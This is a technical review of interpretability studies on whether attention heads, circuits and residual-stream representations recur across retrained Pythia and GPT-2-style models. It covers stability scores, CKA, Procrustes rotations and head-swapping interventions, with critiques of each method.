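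Rivière and Trott therefore changed the sentences. When they wrote "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,1) still attended from "lamb" to "friendly", but head (3,2) mostly attended to "of". Head (3,2) behaves much like a previous-token head, although in the original sentences it attended somewhat more to disambiguating words than to preceding words in general. Head (3,1) is a better candidate for a specialised role, but a narrow one. When a verb or an earlier noun disambiguated the word, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to that verb or noun were almost all different, and most were in layer 6. Pythia-410M had several heads that kept attending to the disambiguating word through all of these changes.

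### What happened when they disabled the heads

To test whether the model uses these heads, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. This makes every attention score in the head zero, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over the available tokens. The head can still copy information, but it no longer selects where to copy from. In a second version of the test, they reset the two matrices to their values at step 1. As controls, they did the same to heads (3,3) and (3,4), the only other heads in the layer.

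In Pythia-14M, zeroing the two candidate heads lowered the R² by about 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, averaged over training. Restoring the early weights gave a difference of about 0.05. These are large effects for a model whose final R² is only 0.15. Disabling (3,1) did more damage early in training, and disabling (3,2) did more later, a shift Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". At the last checkpoints, disabling (3,2) alone lowered layer 3's score almost as much as disabling both. By the end of training, the model depended more on (3,2), which resembles a previous-token head, than on (3,1), whose attention is more specialised.

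Rivière and Trott edited each head's own matrices, which avoids a common technical error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that blanking part of the attention layer's final output, a natural way to code an ablation, doesn't isolate a head, because the heads are already mixed together in that output. On a copying task, the five heads that seemed most important under this method included none of the five found by a correct one. The paper recommends testing on data not used to choose the heads, but Rivière and Trott used the same sentences for both steps. With only two control heads, it is also hard to say how unusual the damage was.

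In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott disabled the six heads that had done best across all the sentence changes. The R² averaged over layers fell by only about 0.001 more than with matched control heads, and there was no detectable difference in the best-performing layer. These heads had the most convincing attention patterns, but disabling them had the least effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads may do the same work, since this model has 16 times as many heads as the smaller one.

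### The same search in nine more runs

In an appendix, Rivière and Trott repeat the search for disambiguating heads in the nine new runs of Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints of each. Performance rose sharply at similar checkpoints in every run, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, regardless of where the strongest head was. That head was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

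The previous-token head's layer varies between runs, but far less than it would by chance. If each run's layer were drawn at random from the six, the probability that all nine would fall in the same two layers would be below one in a thousand. The architecture and data seem to restrict the head to the two middle layers, and the seed determines which one it occupies.

The number of heads with this role is less clear. The original model had two candidates in layer 3, (3,1) and (3,2), but for the new runs Rivière and Trott report the layer of the strongest head and do not count the others. They plot every head in layers 3 and 4 but don't establish that each run has a similar pair, or that one head takes over from another.

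A more serious problem with treating this as a replication of a specialised role is that the strongest head in each run could be an ordinary previous-token head. Rivière and Trott repeated only the first stage of their analysis on the new runs, using the original sentences, in which the disambiguating word comes directly before the noun. They did not insert "sort of" or disable any heads. Trott's separate study found previous-token heads in the same runs, in the same two layers and at about the same time, so the two studies may have measured the same heads. Running the "sort of" sentences through the nine models would be an easy way to find out.

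Rivière and Trott also found that the runs learn about word order at similar times. They compared the probability of a normal phrase, such as "wooden beam", with that of its reversal, "beam wooden". In all nine runs, the preference for the normal order changed abruptly around steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. This preference predicted disambiguation performance better than the training step did, which links two behaviours of the model but doesn't identify the heads responsible.

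Rivière and Trott attribute the variation in layer to the starting weights. But in van der Wal and colleagues' runs, the seed also changed the batches, so the data could have influenced which layer the heads formed in.

### Whether the models rely on previous-token heads

Trott's own experiment includes no ablations. In a blog post about the study, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the score "purely behavioral" and says that identifying a head's function would take a causal intervention, but still considers a head that always attends to the previous token a reasonable candidate for the role. Trott requires two circuits to share a function to count as the same, and the experiment measured timing and location instead. It shows that every run develops at least one head with strong attention to the previous token. What the head copies from that token, and whether any later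 layer uses it, could still differ between runs. Trott counts similar timing as extra support for a match, but it could also result from the shared warm-up, which affects every head in every run.

Baherwani and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence. In Pythia runs, they compared the first checkpoint that could complete a repeated string with the one just before it. They recorded the attention patterns of individual heads at the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one, leaving its other weights unchanged. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads closed most of the performance gap. One of these heads had changed from nearly even attention to a previous-token pattern, and another had learned to attend to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues report that the model needed both.

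This change came at very different points in different runs, unlike the onset in Trott's study, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The two results are compatible if the heads that support copying are not always the first to attend to the previous token. Once one head in a run has a high score, Trott's maximum hardly changes when a second or third head starts attending to the previous token. Counting the heads above some threshold at every checkpoint in every run would show whether the later heads emerge with timing as regular as the first.

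## Matching every head across retrained GPT-style models

Bali and colleagues took every head in a finished model, whatever its role, and looked for its closest counterpart in other runs, whereas Trott followed one head role through training. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two optimisers (the rules that update the weights). The other two use the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, one with each optimiser. They trained 50 runs of each smaller configuration and five of each GPT-2-small configuration, for a total of 1,210 models, the smallest with 7 million parameters.

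### The stability score

The score starts from one run, the anchor, and rates each of its heads in four steps:

1. Feed the same prompt to the anchor and to another run. Treat the attention patterns of one head from each as two long lists of numbers, A and B, and compute their cosine similarity, Σ A_ij B_ij / (√Σ A_ij² × √Σ B_ij²). Identical patterns score 1.
2. Average this similarity over all prompts.
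3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with every other run, and average the results.

Suppose there are three runs with three heads per layer. After step 2, one head of the anchor might have these similarities:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Run 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | **0.65** | 0.65 |

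The head's stability is (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.80. Step 3 searches the whole layer, so the arbitrary numbering of heads has no effect. For the main results, Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, including stories, dialogues, recipes and code. They asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens.

Several heads in the anchor can match the same head in another run. For example, the anchor's layer might have three previous-token heads and an induction head, while the same layer in another run has one of each and two unusual heads. All four anchor heads would have a perfect match, so the layer would score 1. If the other run were the anchor, its two unusual heads would have no good match and the score would be lower. A score of 1 therefore means that every pattern in the anchor's layer also occurs in the other runs, but the layers may still contain different sets of heads. Bali and colleagues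 report their layer results for a single anchor per configuration.

### The middle layers agree least

In the model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. Bali and colleagues found a similar dip in their other deep models. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network.

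The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The comparison between the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models is the cleanest, because they all trained on 2 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The 12-layer models trained on 9 billion tokens from a different collection.

Some heads might score badly only because they formed in a different layer, as Trott's previous-token heads sometimes did. Bali and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison and allowed matches in any layer. In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, this raised the number of candidates for each head from 8 to 64. Scores rose only slightly, and the dip in the middle layers remained. Most best matches still came from the same depth, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did. Heads forming in different layers therefore explains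 little of the dip. Many middle-layer heads have patterns that no head in the other run closely reproduces.

Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the other heads in its own layer and run. Heads in early and late layers tended to resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinct. This complicates the stability results, because if all eight heads in a layer have almost the same pattern, each will have a good match in any run with the same kind of layer. The perfect score in layer 1 could therefore reflect a lack of variety as much as a reliable division of roles. A stricter test would check whether a head is more similar to its best match in another run than to any of its neighbours in its own run.

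### How similar unrelated heads look

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Bali and colleagues don't report this baseline, but we calculate one below for a simple pair of heads.

Compare a perfect previous-token head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of n tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so both heads have a weight of 1 there. At token i, the even head gives each available token a weight of 1/i, and the two patterns overlap only at the previous token, where the product of the weights is 1/i. Over the whole prompt, the products add up to H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The squared weights add up to n for the previous-token head. For the even head they add up to H_n, because token i contributes i × (1/i)² = 1/i. This gives

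cosine similarity = H_n / (√n × √H_n) = √(H_n / n)

| Tokens in prompt | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

One of these heads selects a single token and the other selects none, but on a five-token prompt they look about as similar as the average best-matched pair in layer 5.

Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to six lengths, from 5 to 50 words, and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. The score's floor also falls as prompts get longer, which may explain part of the drop. Identical patterns score 1 at any length, so a lower floor mainly reduces the scores of heads without a good match, which are most common in the middle layers.

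The floor for this pair is between 0.25 and 0.47 at the lengths of the main prompts, so it can't account for a score of 0.70 by itself. But unrelated heads can score much higher if they both put most of their attention on the first token, as heads in language models often do when no other token is relevant to them. If two heads each put 70 per cent there and the rest on one other token, different for each head, their similarity on a long prompt is about 0.84. Longer prompts don't remove this overlap. The model settings that Bali and colleagues list add a beginning-of-text token to each prompt by default, which would give every head the same first token to use in this way.

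Taking the best match further raises the similarity expected between unrelated heads, just as taking the highest score could favour larger models in Trott's study. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows the same effect when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers from two models. If the similarities of unrelated heads varied like independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 8 would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8. This favours layers with more heads and may help explain why Bali and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in models with 16 heads per layer than in models with 8.

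Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling one model's inputs, so that each input is paired with the wrong partner, and recomputing the whole statistic, including the maximum. For attention heads, this could mean comparing one head's pattern on a prompt with another head's pattern on a different prompt of the same length. Purely positional patterns, such as attending to the previous token, would still match after the shuffle, so the drop in similarity would measure how much of a match depends on the text.

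The score also doesn't measure what a head copies, but Bali and colleagues analyzed the heads' outputs separately. They measured the distances between each head's outputs on different prompts, then placed heads with similar distances close together on a two-dimensional map. Heads from many configurations clustered by relative depth. This suggests that heads at the same relative depth do related work, but it doesn't show that a particular head role recurs in every run.

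### Query weights and weight decay

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues correlated query weight size with stability across the layers of each configuration. The correlation was −0.51 and −0.82 for the two GPT-2-small configurations, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 for the models with four or eight layers. The consistent sign is more convincing than the size of any one value, since the correlation for a four-layer model uses only four points. The correlations for two-layer models are uninformative, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

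Comparing the optimisers Adam and AdamW is a better test. AdamW is a version of Adam, a common optimiser, that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). In otherwise identical models, AdamW clearly increased stability in all models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but the gains were small in the shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was nearly the same with both optimisers. Many developers use AdamW for large language models, so the results with Adam may overstate how much the heads of such models vary.

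However, AdamW could raise the stability score either by leading different runs to learn more similar head roles or by making attention more even. Smaller query weights produce smaller attention scores, which the softmax turns into more even attention. If all query weights were zero, every head would spread its attention evenly and every layer would have a stability of exactly 1. The similar perplexity makes a severe form of this effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a milder one. The same effect could also produce the negative correlation with query weights. Measuring how evenly the heads attend under each optimiser would help separate these explanations.

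Query weights are also an imperfect measure of how selective a head is, because smaller key weights can cancel out larger query weights. Large query weights may therefore accompany instability without causing it.

### Whether unstable heads matter more

Bali and colleagues tested whether the unstable heads do anything useful, since their variation would be harmless if they didn't. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Within each layer, they computed the correlation between a head's stability and this rise. A negative correlation means that removing a less stable head tends to do more harm.

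The correlations fell with depth, and Bali and colleagues conclude in the abstract that unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than their peers. The evidence for this is weak. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and in a layer with eight heads, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In their summary for general readers on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, they limit the claim to "some deeper layers".

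The experiment is some evidence that unstable heads are useful. But perplexity on general text is a poor measure of what a head contributes to a specific task, and other heads may compensate when one is missing.

### Comparing the residual stream

Runs with different heads still make similar predictions, so they may carry similar information in the residual stream. Bali and colleagues compared the streams of different runs with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The method first makes a table for each model that shows how similar its internal vectors are for every pair of inputs. It then adjusts both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, and computes the cosine similarity between them. With K and L for the adjusted tables:

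CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

In the simplest version, the similarity of two vectors is their dot product. Bali and colleagues used a version based on the distance between vectors. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes neither dot products nor distances, so CKA can recognise two streams as equivalent even if every coordinate differs. For example, suppose three inputs have these vectors in two runs:

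| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Run 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | (1, −2) |

The second row is the first row turned by 90 degrees. The coordinates look unrelated, but CKA is exactly 1.

Across configurations, Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it, and that the choice of optimiser made little difference. This fits the idea that runs do similar work with different heads. But the two scores are not on the same scale, because CKA compares whole populations of vectors while the stability score compares individual heads, so we can't tell from a higher CKA alone how much more the streams agree.

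Even unrelated sets of vectors have a CKA above zero, and Gröger and colleagues show that this floor rises as the vectors get wider relative to the number of samples. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors that vary equally in all d dimensions, the simple version of CKA is about d / (n + d). With 100 vectors of width 512, that would be 0.84. The floor for real models is usually much lower, because their vectors vary mostly in a small number of directions, but Bali and colleagues don't describe a shuffled comparison that would show how much lower.

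*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison in a harder case, between small models that had each learned a single language. On translations of the same sentences, CKA averaged 0.78 when the sentences were matched and 0.17 when they were shuffled. Models trained on different languages can thus develop streams with a similar overall shape, which makes it plausible that models trained on the same text do so too. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that CKA doesn't identify the transformation that would turn one model's vectors into the other's.

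### A nearly random rotation between runs

A rotation is the natural transformation to try. Most transformers rescale the residual stream vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that, because of this rescaling, the stream's coordinates can be rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled without changing the model's function, but stretching some directions more than others would change it.

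In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this idea on the nine new runs of Pythia-70M using an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. Let X and Y contain the vectors of two runs for the same tokens, with one row per token and the average subtracted. Among matrices that preserve all lengths and angles, the fit finds the matrix R that minimizes the squared difference between XR and Y.

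The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute M = XᵀY, which records how each coordinate of the first run varies with each coordinate of the second.
2. Write M as U Σ Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations, and Σ stretches each axis by a non-negative amount.
3. Set R = UVᵀ, which keeps the rotations and drops the stretching.

This works because a rotation doesn't change the total length of X, so the squared difference between XR and Y is smallest when their overlap, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is largest. The overlap can't exceed the sum of the stretching amounts in Σ, and R = UVᵀ reaches that limit.

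McCann tested the rotations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia run, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector. Without a rotation, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 at different points in the stream, and was negative from the third layer onwards. With the rotation from the Procrustes fit, it was between 0.85 and 0.99.

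The fitted rotations were large. One way to measure the size of a rotation is its distance from the identity matrix I, which changes nothing:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of R)

A random rotation in many dimensions has a diagonal sum close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d). With 512 dimensions, that is 32.00, and the average across McCann's comparisons was 31.99.

McCann concludes that the rotation between two runs is statistically indistinguishable from a random one, but says in a blog post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, that this claim needs particular scrutiny. The distance alone can't establish it, because many structured matrices also have a diagonal sum near zero. McCann ruled out one alternative, a simple reordering of the coordinates, by showing that the fitted rotations were about as far from any reordering as random rotations would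 be.

McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and obtained a p-value of 1.000. A rotation's eigenvalues lie on a circle, and those of a random rotation are spread almost evenly around it. McCann's test assumes independent values, but these points are more evenly spaced than independent draws. Any evenly spaced set of eigenvalues would produce a p-value near 1, and some highly structured matrices have such eigenvalues.

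Another difficulty is that both tests weight all 512 dimensions equally, although a model's vectors may vary strongly in only some of them. The remaining dimensions provide little signal to determine the rotation, so the fit could look random there even if the two runs had nothing in common. Still, we would expect a nearly random rotation, because the initial weights have no preferred direction and there is therefore no reason for two runs to settle on the same coordinates.

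### Where a rotation is not enough

Good reconstruction after a rotation doesn't show that the runs share the same features. On a small transformer trained to track nested brackets, McCann gave the autoencoder random vectors with the same averages and correlations as the model's real ones. The explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98 for these random vectors, compared with about 0.98 to 0.99 for real vectors from other runs after rotation. Most of the recovery could therefore come from matching averages and correlations.

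A stricter test is whether individual features become active on the same tokens. In the Pythia runs, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two runs was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Agreement was lowest just before the output. The rotation clearly captures something the runs share, but many features still respond differently, which McCann attributes to differences that no rotation can remove.

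The Procrustes fit always returns a rotation, so it can't show that a rotation is the best map between two runs. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a linear map that could also stretch and skew the vectors. With the rotation, the closest vector in the other model was the correct translation for 88.7 per cent of test sentences, against 81.4 per cent with the freer map, but the freer map had a lower squared error, 0.44 against 0.69. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stretching reduces the error but distorts the angles that identify a sentence's neighbours.

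Murphy and Brostow made a similar comparison between language models from different families. They took the direction that makes a given word more likely in one model, mapped it into another model, and measured its effects on the probabilities of other words. When they used a rotation as the map, these effects correlated at 0.78 with those of the second model's own direction, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map. Allowing each axis to stretch removed almost all of the difference. Both studies compare models that differ in more than their seed, so the balance between rotation and stretching could be different for runs of the same model.

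Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a rotated vector works inside another model. They took the vector for a country from an English model, rotated it and inserted it into a German model that was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. This made the inserted country's capital more likely in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the German model's own vector and about 50 per cent for a random one. McCann's steering experiments added only unrotated vectors, so they show that transfer between seeds fails without rotation but don't test whether it succeeds with rotation.

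McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of seven points in the residual stream. All layers share this stream, so if two models were identical apart from a rotation, a single rotation would have to align them at every depth. An easy check would be to fit the rotation at one layer and test it at the others.

McCann tried to align the weights themselves across the bracket-tracking models by reordering heads, changing coordinates within each head and rotating the residual stream, but they still didn't match. The largest average squared difference in any weight matrix was 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because heads that the model doesn't use can end up with almost any weights.

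But the components also differed in importance between models. McCann removed ten components from one model, measured the damage from each and used the results to predict the damage in the other aligned models. The correlations between predicted and actual damage were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' outputs were almost identical. The models were tiny, the task was artificial and only ten components were tested, but the results show that two runs can have closely matching residual streams and still differ in how much they rely on each head and MLP.

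## Runs of equal accuracy that use different numbers of heads

McCann's bracket-tracking models gave almost identical outputs while relying on different heads and MLPs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same kind of difference in language models by counting how many attention heads are needed to carry the answer to a simple task in ten runs of Pythia-160M. All ten runs solve the task at least 90 per cent of the time, but the number needed ranges from one to five.

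### Swapping heads between two prompts

The main task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps by which Pythia-160M finds this name. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the repeated subject) bring this information to the last token. Name-mover heads then use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

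To find out which heads carry the answer, He and colleagues used an interchange intervention:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in the repeated name. The base prompt ends in "John gave a drink to", so its answer is "Mary". The donor prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to", so its answer is "John".
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and record each head's output at the last token.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, but replace the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads, S, with the recorded ones. The rest of the model computes as usual.
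4. Count a success if the model now prefers "John" to "Mary".

The success rate μ_S is the share of prompt pairs on which this works. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest S with a success rate above a threshold τ, and its size is

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

He and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.9.

This size can be smaller than the number of heads the model uses, because the heads in S only have to outweigh the heads outside it, which still carry the old answer. Suppose five heads each add 1 point to the correct name's lead and don't affect one another. Swapping a head turns its +1 into −1. With two heads swapped, the old answer still leads by 3 − 2 = 1, so it takes three swaps to change the answer. Now suppose one head adds 6 points and the other four add 1 each. Swapping the strong head alone is enough, because the old answer then trails by 6 − 4 = 2. Both models use five heads and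 answer correctly, but S contains three heads in the first model and one in the second.

The count also leaves out heads that act at positions before the last token, such as those that detect the repeated name. Because later heads respond to the swapped outputs, a head can affect the answer without copying a name itself. An S-inhibition head, for example, can do so by changing where the name movers attend.

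### Ten runs of Pythia-160M

He and colleagues tested the final checkpoint of the original run and of the nine new PolyPythias runs on 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Run | Accuracy (%) | Heads in smallest set found | Success rate of best single head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0 | 5 | 28.9 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1 | 2 | 86.5 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1 | 1 | 99.4 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6 | 3 | 75.4 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6 | 3 | 27.7 |
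| Seed 5 | 98.4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9 | 2 | 61.4 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5 | 2 | 67.3 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9 | 1 | 97.8 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0 | 2 | 88.9 |

One head is enough in two runs, two heads are enough in four runs, and three heads are enough in another three runs. For the original run, He and colleagues found no sufficient set with fewer than five. Seeds 2 and 5 differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, but swapping just the best head changes the answer for 99.4 per cent of prompt pairs in seed 2 and for only 23.6 per cent in seed 5.

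Counts of three or fewer are exact, because He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads alone in every run and all 10,296 pairs in the four runs that need more than two heads. For larger sets, they used a search that adds one head at a time, keeps the four best sets of each size and considers only the 24 heads with the largest effects. This search can miss a smaller set, so the count for the original run is known only to be between three and five heads.

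Some of the differences depend on the threshold. At 0.85 instead of 0.9, one head would also be enough in seeds 1 and 9. The threshold is harder to meet in seed 3 because that model is less accurate. Swapping all 144 heads reproduces the donor run at the last token, so it succeeds only as often as the model answers donor prompts correctly, about 91 per cent of the time in this seed. A set of heads in seed 3 therefore has to do nearly as well as the whole model to pass 0.9.

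### Other tasks

He and colleagues repeated the test on three more tasks. In subject–verb agreement, the model predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The teacher near the doctors". In the pronoun task, it predicts "she" or "he" after a clause about a named person. In the induction task, a random list contains the same pair of words twice, and the model has to predict the second word of the pair when the first appears again.

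| Task | Accuracy (%) | Heads in smallest set found | Success rate of best single head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 94.5–99.2 | 2 in four runs, 3 in three, 4 in three | 15–84 |
| Pronoun gender | 97.6–100 | 2 in one run, 3 in five, 4 in four | 10–54 |
| Induction | 98.9–99.8 | 12 in four runs, more than 12 in six | 1–17 |

A run that uses few heads for one task may use more for another. Seed 8 needs one head for indirect objects but three each for agreement and pronouns, while seed 5 needs three for indirect objects and two for each of the others. Induction is spread over so many heads that the search, which stopped at 12 heads, often found no sufficient set.

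The same kind of variation occurs in much simpler networks. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to tell whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The networks were small enough to test every possible set of units, so no search was necessary. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

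They also applied the head-swapping test to chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. But they had only one run of each, so the largest language models they compared across seeds had 160 million parameters.

### Five retrainings of GPT-2 small

Stanford's Mistral project trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, using the same recipe but a different random seed for each. A study by He and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's original GPT-2 small on 2,048 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. In the last column, 8.4 means head 4 in layer 8, counting both from zero.

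| Model | Best single head (%) | Best pair (%) | Best three (%) | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
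| Seed 777 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The five Mistral retrainings, which differ only in seed, each need exactly two heads at a threshold of 0.9, and in each of them only one of the 10,296 possible pairs is sufficient. GPT-2 small needs three heads, but this difference can't be attributed to the seed, because OpenAI used different training data and the Mistral models also scale their attention scores differently from layer to layer.

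The heads are also in similar layers across the models, with every pair having one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This suggests that the heads divide the work similarly in all five models, but the interchange test doesn't identify what each head does. In GPT-2 small, all three heads are S-inhibition heads in the published circuit for this task, so they influence which name the model copies but don't copy it themselves.

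Even the agreement on two heads depends partly on the threshold. At 0.95, three of the five retrainings still need two heads, but the others need three.

### How one percentage point changes the count

The best pair of heads in seed 343 succeeds on 90.5 per cent of the 2,048 prompt pairs. With eleven more failures, the model would count as needing three heads instead of two, although it would have barely changed. Seeds 81 and 343 both have a count of two, but the success rates of their best pairs differ by seven percentage points. Success rates are therefore better than counts for comparing runs.

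Small samples make the problem worse. If a set of heads has a true success rate of 0.895, a test on 100 random prompt pairs will put it above 0.9 more than a third of the time. In GPT-2 small and the five retrainings, He and colleagues looked at cases where the best set of a given number of heads falls half a percentage point short of the threshold. With estimates from 100 prompt pairs, that number of heads wrongly appeared to be enough 38 per cent of the time, and with 2,000 pairs it still did so 16 per cent of the time.

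He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish that a set clears the threshold. If the chance of a false claim may be at most α, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / kl(μ, τ), where kl(μ, τ) = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

The quantity kl(μ, τ) measures how easy it is to tell a success rate of μ from one of τ. When μ is close to the threshold τ, it shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so establishing the claim takes about four times as many interventions if the gap is halved. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, the minimum is about 70 interventions for seed 81's pair and about 19,000 for seed 343's. He and colleagues' test, which also had to find the right set among 106 candidates, took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343.

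### Drift within a single run

The number of heads can also change during training while accuracy stays almost level. He and colleagues followed the original run of Pythia-160M through 19 checkpoints from step 20,000 to the end. Its accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, but the smallest set of heads they found changed size in 12 of the 18 intervals between checkpoints. Seven of those changes were between one head and more than one, and these are certain because they tested every head individually. The success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

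This run needs up to five heads at its final checkpoint, but it would have counted as a one-head run if EleutherAI had stopped training at a particular earlier point. Its count covered the same range during training as the counts of all ten runs do at the end, so part of the difference between the final checkpoints is probably drift. To separate drift from lasting differences between seeds, researchers could average each run's success rates over many late checkpoints and compare the averages, but He and colleagues examined only three checkpoints in each of the nine new runs.

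Some changes in the head count occur because the success rate moves slightly across the threshold. In the GPT-2 retraining with seed 21, the success rate of the best pair was 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and then 96.3 per cent over the second half of training. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the head count goes from two to three and back to two, though the rate never moves by more than three points. The fall from 93 to 29 per cent in Pythia-160M is much too large to explain this way.

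Over short stretches of training, the leading head changes less often than the number of heads. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy, in all ten Pythia runs and on all four tasks. Of 161 such comparisons, the count at 0.9 changed in 66, and the head with the largest average effect changed in 21. Over most of training, the top heads often change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement in Pythia models, found no model with the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the information early on, and a head in layer 13 later took over.

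### Whether the algorithm changes too

A model may still follow the same steps when different heads carry the answer. In the same original run of Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, around step 14,000. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance did not drop.

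Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the model's performance depends on each of the three steps for finding the indirect object. For each step, they ablated the heads that perform it and divided the drop in performance by the drop from ablating every head that could contribute at that point. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 per cent throughout, and the shares for the other two steps were generally above 50 per cent. None of these shares shifted sharply when individual heads gained or lost a role. They found the same stability in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

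These results are compatible with the drift in the number of heads. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads with each role afresh at every checkpoint, so a circuit with one dominant name mover could get the same score as a circuit with five weaker ones. The test would have detected a switch to a method without name movers, but not a change in how much each name mover contributed.

Tigges and colleagues studied one run of each model size, so they did not test whether the algorithm is also the same across seeds. It probably is for the indirect-object task, since a run can redistribute the steps among its heads without changing them. Applying the same measurements to the nine new runs would test this. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

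Circuit-finding methods can return different circuits even for a single model, which is a further reason for caution. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections and removes those that make little difference to the output. Changing only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer led to substantially different circuits.

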